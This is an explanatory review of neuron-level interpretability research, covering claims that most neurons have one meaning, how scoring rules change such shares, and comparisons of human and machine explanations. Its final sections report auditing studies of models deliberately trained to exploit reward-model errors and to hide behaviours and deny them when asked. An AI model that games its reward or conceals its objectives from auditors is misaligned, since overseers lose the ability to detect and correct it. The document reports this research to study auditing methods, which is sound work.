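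Cammarata reached the 70 percent figure in 2026 with the help of newer AI tools, according to Hindustan Times. GPT-2 XL had not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 percent must come from better tools, an easier criterion or both. The sample size is not a serious problem, because 500 randomly chosen neurons give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The criterion matters more, because a neuron can have one main meaning and still get a low simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is "the word 'stop'". If "stop" appears five times in 100 tokens, once after "don't", a scorer that predicts a response to all five gets a correlation of 0.44. This is far below 0.8, although most people would agree that the neuron has a single meaning.

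As thezvi points out, the figures of 1.7 and 90 percent are not directly comparable. The last row of the table uses a different network and unit as well as a different criterion.

### Counting poles instead of neurons

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 XL, activations can be strongly positive but only slightly negative. Many newer language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which has two lists of input weights, g and u:

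activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first factor, the gate, is close to g·x when g·x is large and positive, and close to zero when g·x is large and negative. The second factor, u·x, can be positive or negative. If g·x is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so the activation is about 12 when u·x is 3 and about −12 when u·x is −3. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the model's internal state, so positive and negative activations push that state in opposite directions.

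A neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, can respond to different things. If a neuron is strongly positive on legal French and strongly negative on baseball, counting poles gives two successes, while counting neurons gives one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If 90 percent of poles respond mainly to one thing, and whether one pole does so is independent of the other, then both poles do so in only 81 percent of neurons, and many of those neurons may still have two meanings.

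Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, and Transluce also explained them separately. But the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B is a share of poles, so it does not mean that 90 percent of the model's neurons have a single meaning.

### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay with the 90 percent figure, appeared on 15 October 2026. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. In that audit, roughly 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

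In the essay, Cammarata mainly argues against superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons. Superposition allows unrelated features to share a neuron, but he thinks the features that share one are usually related. In his account, which he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

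Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, an image model. The researchers who first studied it could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made standard improvements to the architecture but kept the same number of parameters and the same training data, and he now finds 99 to 100 percent of that layer easy to interpret. If a network of the same size can be this interpretable, a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

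This is a stronger argument than reinterpreting old images, because he changed the suspected cause and the result changed too. It still relies on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, and it concerns image models. Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition, since a network can represent further properties as combinations of neurons.

Offshoots make it easier to fit several meanings under one heading. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is sensible, but a long enough chain of such steps can connect almost any two things, so a reader who looks only at the finished neuron could invent one. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, because the meanings should appear in the same order as in the chain. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held wherever he has watched neurons grow, including in the least legible neurons he could find when he retrained the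 original InceptionV1.

#### How the rules change the share

Cammarata says in a note that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts, on the layer, and on "what you view as 'one thing'". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one meaning or two. He doubts that a single score matters much, but says he restored one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. In smaller sets he examined more closely, he found that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

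The effect of such choices can be large. Suppose an auditor reads ten poles:

- Two respond to one thing at every level of activation.
- Five respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something related.
- One responds strongly to one thing and weakly to something unrelated.
- One responds strongly to the same idiom in two languages.
- One responds strongly to two unrelated things.

The share of poles that respond to "one thing" then depends on two rules:

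| | Related things count as one | Related things count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activations only | 90% | 80% |
| All activations | 80% | 20% |

Nothing about the ten poles differs between the four cells, only the rules that a person chose.

The tools can also make a neuron look less unified than it is. Cammarata's neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to activate in several unrelated contexts, but in many of them the next word was "boat". The software missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Such errors lower the share, and a looser standard for what counts as related raises it.

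Neel Nanda considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose. He called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The ten poles show how much that definition leaves to judgment, so a reader could accept every observation in the audit and still report a much lower number.

### Grouping a neuron's uses by circuit

In the companion paper, published on 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, try to avoid part of this dispute by defining a neuron's uses through its connections. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which many of a layer's neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. They looked for three signs that single neurons are workable units: a few strong activations should account for most of a neuron's effect, each neuron should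 have few functions, and short descriptions should predict its behaviour.

#### How many activations matter

For each token, the team kept the strongest activations among the neurons of the chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2 percent to zero, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. This raised the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability of the correct token would fall by about 6 percent on average (using a geometric mean).

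That is a small increase in average loss for removing so many activations, but it could come from a few predictions getting much worse. The average would rise by the same amount if 99 of every 100 tokens kept the same probability and the other became over 300 times less probable. Tigges and colleagues report only modest effects on the model's capabilities.

They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's earlier finding that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, but the two groups may mean different things by "highest". Over a million tokens, the top 3 percent contains 30,000 activations, while a person labelling a neuron usually sees ten or twenty. Most of a neuron's effect could come from those 30,000 even if the top ten contribute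 very little.

#### Modes

To find a neuron's functions, the team traced, across many contexts, which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output. They then clustered the resulting small circuits, and each cluster is a mode. Suppose a neuron fires on "Java" in texts about coffee and in texts about programming. It has one mode if the same earlier neurons excite it and the same later neurons use its output in both cases. It has two if coffee neurons drive it in one case and code neurons in the other, and different later neurons use its output.

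Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, like the Colorado neuron that occasionally represents tornadoes. They claim that a short list covers a neuron's important uses, which is weaker than claiming that each neuron means one thing.

Modes have an advantage over topics, because a person doesn't have to decide whether coffee and programming are related. But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same cluster, and how small a mode's effect must be before a neuron counts as having one main use.

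#### Testing the descriptions

Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways, including the following:

- In detection, a judge model was 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.
- In simulation, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token where it was strongly active. The team removed the neuron, measured the damage, and put the predicted activations in its place. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.
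- In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. Some of this text produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text has a known weakness, which is that random passages rarely include near misses. Even an accurate judge can also produce many false alarms when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that do not. The judge correctly accepts 95 passages and wrongly accepts 495, so only about one in six of its positive predictions is right.

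The simulation result is the most informative of the three because it measures how the description's errors affect the model. OpenAI's ablation score worked similarly. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of that, 73 percent means the description undid about 0.006. The figure covers only strong activations, so it does not show how well a description predicts the neuron across ordinary text.

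Input synthesis is a demanding test of whether a description identifies something that excites a neuron, but, like CoSy, it can miss what the description leaves out. A description that mentioned only Colorado, and not tornadoes, could still produce record activations in the Colorado neuron.

### Larger models need more neurons

The result about weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token.

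In all four families of dense models, which do not use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
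|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that larger networks are sparser, but the rising number matters more to someone who wants to explain one prediction. At five minutes per neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons for a single token by hand would take about 13 years.

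The neuron counts in the table are far larger than the roughly 200 neurons in the circuits that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "are" and "is". Those circuits only have to account for the difference between two possible tokens in one kind of sentence, while the neurons in the table have to preserve the model's predictions on text in general.

inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8 percent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Once its neurons are included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

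The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly tokens about cooking, a neuron in that expert will activate strongly on only a few kinds of token, even if it would respond to many others. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply to that model.

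### Judging neurons by what they write

All the counts so far depend at least partly on what makes a neuron fire. In a study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's internal state. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author would probably count as polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same name both times. Neither way of counting is wrong, but counting by outputs treats the software and the author as one thing because their names share a token.

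The 1 percent is a share of cases and Cammarata's 90 percent is a share of poles, so neither figure directly confirms the other. Suppose a neuron's positive pole adds one concept in half of the cases and its negative pole adds an unrelated one in the other half. The neuron passes in every case because it never adds both concepts at once, but a person labelling the whole neuron would have to list two meanings.

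Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output keeps its meaning when moved to other layers. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them, so someone labelling a whole network can interpret outputs from different layers in much the same terms.

Facts were harder to locate. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore interpret each neuron correctly and still not know which combination the model needs to recall the fact.

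### Labelling, predicting and understanding

OpenAI labeled every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and Transluce labeled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so all of these neurons count as explained if a label is enough. A stricter count would include only neurons whose labels predict their activations on new text, or whose predicted activations can replace the real ones, and Tigges and colleagues tested for both.

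Even perfect predictions for individual neurons would not explain the network, because neurons act together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but it could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or four. Most combinations probably do nothing special, but labels for single neurons cannot show which ones do.

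Cammarata expects the work to become easier as it proceeds. In passages quoted by thezvi, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved part limits what its neighbours can be. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. This would help offset the growing number of neurons, but it is still a prediction, as nobody has finished the project. He calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need.

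The text researchers test neurons on also limits what their counts can show. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but reminds readers that the original purpose of taking networks apart was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description can be 95 percent accurate on ordinary text and still fail on the rare prompt that produces such behaviour, because rare cases have little effect on an average, even when they are dangerous.

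A partial explanation of a network can be useful if it covers enough neurons to find some that suit the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their outputs to a model's internal state steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

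Reliably estimating the share of a network that has been explained would require a procedure that other researchers can repeat. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) identifies two old problems with reading neurons directly. Studies listed neurons without stating a threshold, and readings from one study did not carry over to the next. The paper proposes treating a reading as a measurement, with a declared set of inputs, a stated unit and resolution, and conditions for its use. It takes no position on whether it is better to read neurons or learned features.

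inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent. Its result will be hard to compare with his unless it also counts poles, uses the same cut-off for weak activations and treats offshoots in the same way. Fixing those rules before anyone reads the neurons would at least prevent a researcher from adjusting them to reach a preferred number.

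## People and machines compared on the same tasks

inneratom-ai will need people, models or both to label its neurons, and the choice matters if they would label them differently. Researchers have compared people with machines at writing explanations, judging whether a unit is interpretable and auditing a model. Others have tested whether machine-made heat maps help people predict a classifier's mistakes. A language model often graded both sides, which complicates the results.

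### Writing explanations

For its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI paid contractors to write explanations of neurons. GPT-4 scored the explanations by simulation, and OpenAI concluded that the contractors' explanations were better than GPT-4's. A scoring bias towards GPT-4's own wording cannot account for this result, because it would have raised the scores of GPT-4's explanations. The scores may even understate the contractors' lead, because GPT-4 was a weaker scorer than people and may have missed some of what the contractors wrote.

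Another comparison had the opposite result. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method in which a language model summarises the phrases that most activate a unit, then writes new text to fit that summary. As in CoSy, the score is how many standard deviations the unit's average activation on that text is above its average on unrelated text. SASC's explanations scored higher than human ones on features that earlier researchers had extracted from BERT. But the model that wrote the explanations also wrote the test texts, and it may be better at illustrating its own phrasing than a person's.

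SASC also recovered 88 percent of the known descriptions of artificial units. It still recovered about 67 percent when noise was added or the collection of text was restricted. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high, because SASC drew its phrases from the dataset that defined the units.

#### One researcher against Llama and Claude

EleutherAI compared human and model explanations of GPT-2 features in an early version of its pipeline. Gonçalo Paulo, who also ran the scoring experiments, labelled 35 features by hand, and language models explained 350. Llama 3 70B scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing, and the team concluded that the human and model explanations were similar.

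With only 35 features, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the standard deviation of scores across features is 0.14, the margin of error is about 0.05 for the average of 35 features and 0.015 for the average of 350. The fuzzing scorer was also poor at rejecting wrongly marked texts, which made it harder to tell good explanations from bad ones.

The team's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, includes human explanations of 100 features. These are the median scores:

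| Who wrote the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

On fuzzing and detection, the scores of the person and the two larger models are too close to tell apart. The spread of the scores implies that a median of 100 features has a margin of error of roughly 0.035, which is several times the differences between the three.

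The person did better on simulation, which depends on how strongly a feature responds at each token. The human explanations may have identified the activating words more precisely. It is hard to tell how reliable the person's lead is. According to the paper, the middle half of the human simulation scores lies between 0.32 and 0.39, a surprisingly narrow range given that the paper also describes individual features with simulation scores of 0.04 and 0.73.

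#### Three attempts against 25

Choi and colleagues ran a closer comparison on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four experts each described a few neurons, and the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a member of the research team, then described 100. The expert and the fine-tuned explainer used the same activating examples. The expert, who could also check each description with the scorer and revise it, wrote an average of three per neuron, while the explainer generated 25. The team then scored each side's best description of each neuron on new texts.

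| Scorer | Expert's average | Explainer's average | Neurons on which the explainer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the task | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 |

The explainer's lead is statistically significant with both scorers, so it does not depend entirely on the fine-tuned one. But the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, compared with the expert's three. If all 28 descriptions were equally likely to be the best, the explainer would win 25 ÷ 28 = 89 percent of the time. It won 75 percent of the time with the fine-tuned scorer, so the expert's individual attempts may have been better than the explainer's. This comparison is rough, because the expert learned from earlier attempts and the final scores came from different texts.

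The additional attempts are still a real advantage, because a machine can make them easily. The result shows that the whole automated procedure can outperform one expert working for a few minutes, which is the relevant comparison for someone with half a million neurons to label.

A small difference in score can also mean little to a reader. For one neuron, the explainer wrote "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", gave three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert also named reinforcement learning, gave a longer list of examples that included "efficiency" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74. A researcher could learn from either description what the neuron is mainly about.

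#### Speed

The expert spent six hours on the 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. EleutherAI's early pipeline took about three seconds to write each explanation on a single graphics processor. At that rate, explaining the 1.5 million GPT-2 features that EleutherAI used to estimate costs would take 55 days. At the expert's pace, it would take 90,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work.

These times come from different models and kinds of unit, and the expert's time includes revision, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close. Adding processors would also easily shorten the computing time, while hiring more people would introduce more disagreement between readers.

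### Judging whether a unit is interpretable

A person can see a pattern in a unit's activating examples without being able to describe it. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore tested whether people could predict a unit's behaviour without writing a label. Participants saw one set of images that activated the unit strongly and another that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images should activate it more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

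The team collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units from nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), the network in which Olah and Cammarata had studied curve detectors. Every question in the test has a correct answer, so the test does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether a unit looks clear.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images would look to a person. Suppose new image A has a similarity of 0.7 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, while new image B has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6. The difference is 0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, so the program chooses A. The machine interpretability score measures how well this procedure identifies the right image across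 many pairs.

The machine score correlated well with the earlier human results, and a new experiment with people supported its predictions. The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Collecting as many human answers per unit as in the first study would have required about 12 billion answers.

The program predicts what ordinary viewers will find similar, but the images that activate a unit may share features those viewers don't notice. Cammarata needed years to see a V shape in the cats and cars that activate InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55. Most people would miss such a pattern, and a measure based on ordinary visual similarity could miss it too, so the program is a safer substitute for a panel of typical viewers than for an expert.

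#### Finding the odd one out

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. A person or language model reads several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the intruder. If four passages are about court rulings and the fifth is about gardening, the intruder is easy to spot. With five passages, random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

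The test does not use an explanation, so a badly worded one cannot lower the score. But it cannot replace an explanation, because finding the intruder does not show whether the feature responds to rulings, courts or legal language in general. Like other tests that use random non-activating texts, it can also be too easy, since a passage about gardening is easier to spot among legal texts than one about a contract.

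Paulo and Belrose found that people and models broadly agreed on which features were easy. This agreement has to be compared with the level expected by chance. If a person and a model each find 80 percent of intruders but make unrelated mistakes, they will both be right 64 percent of the time and both wrong 4 percent of the time, so they will agree on 68 percent of questions even if different questions were hard for each.

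#### Ratings of written explanations

Automated scores of explanations agree only moderately with human ratings. EleutherAI found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Even a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in the human ranking unexplained. These figures come from only 81 explanations, so the likely ranges are wide, about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, and another sample could reverse the order of the two methods.

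### Predicting mistakes with heat maps

An explanation can score well without helping the person who reads it. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether heat maps helped people work out which wrong label an image classifier had given a picture. If a map shows how the classifier works, people who see it should predict the classifier's errors better.

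The study used 150 online workers and pictures that the classifier had labelled wrongly. Each worker saw a picture with its correct label and tried to pick the classifier's answer from five options, the other four of which were random labels. Some workers also saw five maps produced by three methods. These were GradCAM, a method that hid all but the most important part of the picture, and a method that averaged gradients over slightly altered copies of the picture.

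In the first experiment, workers were right 73 percent of the time with the maps and 81 percent without them. The comparison is flawed because the two conditions used different pictures and most workers took part in both.

The second experiment used the same 200 pictures in both conditions and kept the workers separate. Accuracy was 63 percent with the maps and 73 percent without. Shen and Huang also sorted the pictures by the probable cause of the mistake:

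| Probable cause of the mistake | Pictures | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| It chose another object in the picture | 20 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| The two objects look alike | 112 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| It relied on the background | 18 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| The "correct" label was wrong | 6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Nearly all the overall loss came from objects that look alike. Workers could often solve these without knowing anything about the classifier. If it mistakes one breed of dog for another, and the other options are a teapot, a bridge, a violin and a bus, the other breed is obviously the right answer. The maps may have distracted people from this clue. Harder options, such as four other breeds, would have tested much better whether the maps reveal anything about the classifier.

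The maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier used part of an object or picked the wrong object, where location matters, but neither gain was statistically significant. Workers also saw all five maps together, so they could have overlooked a useful one. The study is good evidence that adding heat maps can make people worse at a task, but it does not show that every heat map would do so or that a trained researcher would have the same difficulty.

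### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditing is a harder task, in which the investigator does not know what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that grades a language model's answers during training. Four teams at Anthropic then investigated the trained model without knowing its objective.

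Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model through an interface, and it failed. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of interpretability tools, because the successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate.

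*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that Anthropic gave the same kind of task. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of its individual investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

Repeating an investigation is easier for a machine than for a team of people. If ten independent investigations each had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 percent. The actual runs may have repeated the same mistakes, which would make this probability lower. Someone would also still have to recognise the right answer, because the other reports might contain plausible but wrong objectives.

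The human teams' success rate of three in four is not directly comparable to the agent's 13 percent, because each team pooled the work of several people over days, and the teams and agents did not have identical tools. Still, the results suggest that in 2025 a single automated run was a poor substitute for a skilled team.

#### Whether interpretability tools help an auditor

*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models. Researchers had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it when asked. They then had an agent investigate the models with different sets of tools to measure how much each set helped.

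The agent did best with tools that tested the model from outside, especially ones that had another model generate varied prompts. Some interpretability tools also helped, but a tool that produced useful evidence by itself did not always improve the agent's final answer, because the agent still had to choose the tool, notice the relevant clue and pursue it. For example, a feature labelled "flattery" doesn't help much if the agent treats it as one of many irrelevant features.

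Other results from 2026 are more favourable to interpretability. Anthropic's agents used a Natural Language Autoencoder to find the cause of Haiku 3.5's altered behaviour without training data, though the autoencoder may have learned part of the answer from Haiku. Shone and Dunlap found that labelled neurons helped an auditor uncover behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Whether a tool helps an auditor who can already question the model therefore seems to depend on the tool, the hidden behaviour and the auditor's ability to use the tool.

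Researchers had planted a secret in each of these models, so each audit had a known correct answer. However, a behaviour created by a short period of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. An auditor who knows there is something to find will also search differently from one who has to decide whether anything is wrong.

### One judge or many readers

A model can judge thousands of explanations using the same instructions, but the scores depend on which model is used. In EleutherAI's tests, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude as the scorer, 0.29 with Llama 70B and 0.26 with Llama 8B. These differences are a good reason to use the same judge for people's and machines' explanations, and then to repeat the comparison with another judge.

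Averaging repeated scores from one judge does not remove that judge's bias. Suppose an explanation deserves a score of 0.6. Four readers with different tastes give it 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which average to 0.6. A model biased toward long lists of examples might give it 0.75 every time. The model is more consistent than the readers but less accurate than their average. If the readers share a bias, averaging their scores does not remove it either.

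How people write for a model judge can also affect the comparison. Choi and colleagues let their expert revise descriptions to raise the score, so the expert was partly writing for the scorer. EleutherAI notes that people do not always write with detection or fuzzing in mind, and that explanations people find good may need different measures. An expert who wrote for a colleague could score lower for leaving out examples the colleague would not need.

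OpenAI's contractors generally preferred the explanations that GPT-4 had scored higher, which is some evidence that its scores matched human judgement. For a direct check, researchers could ask several people to compare human and machine explanations of the same units, without telling them who wrote each one, and then test their choices on new inputs. If people preferred one kind of explanation 60 percent of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference.
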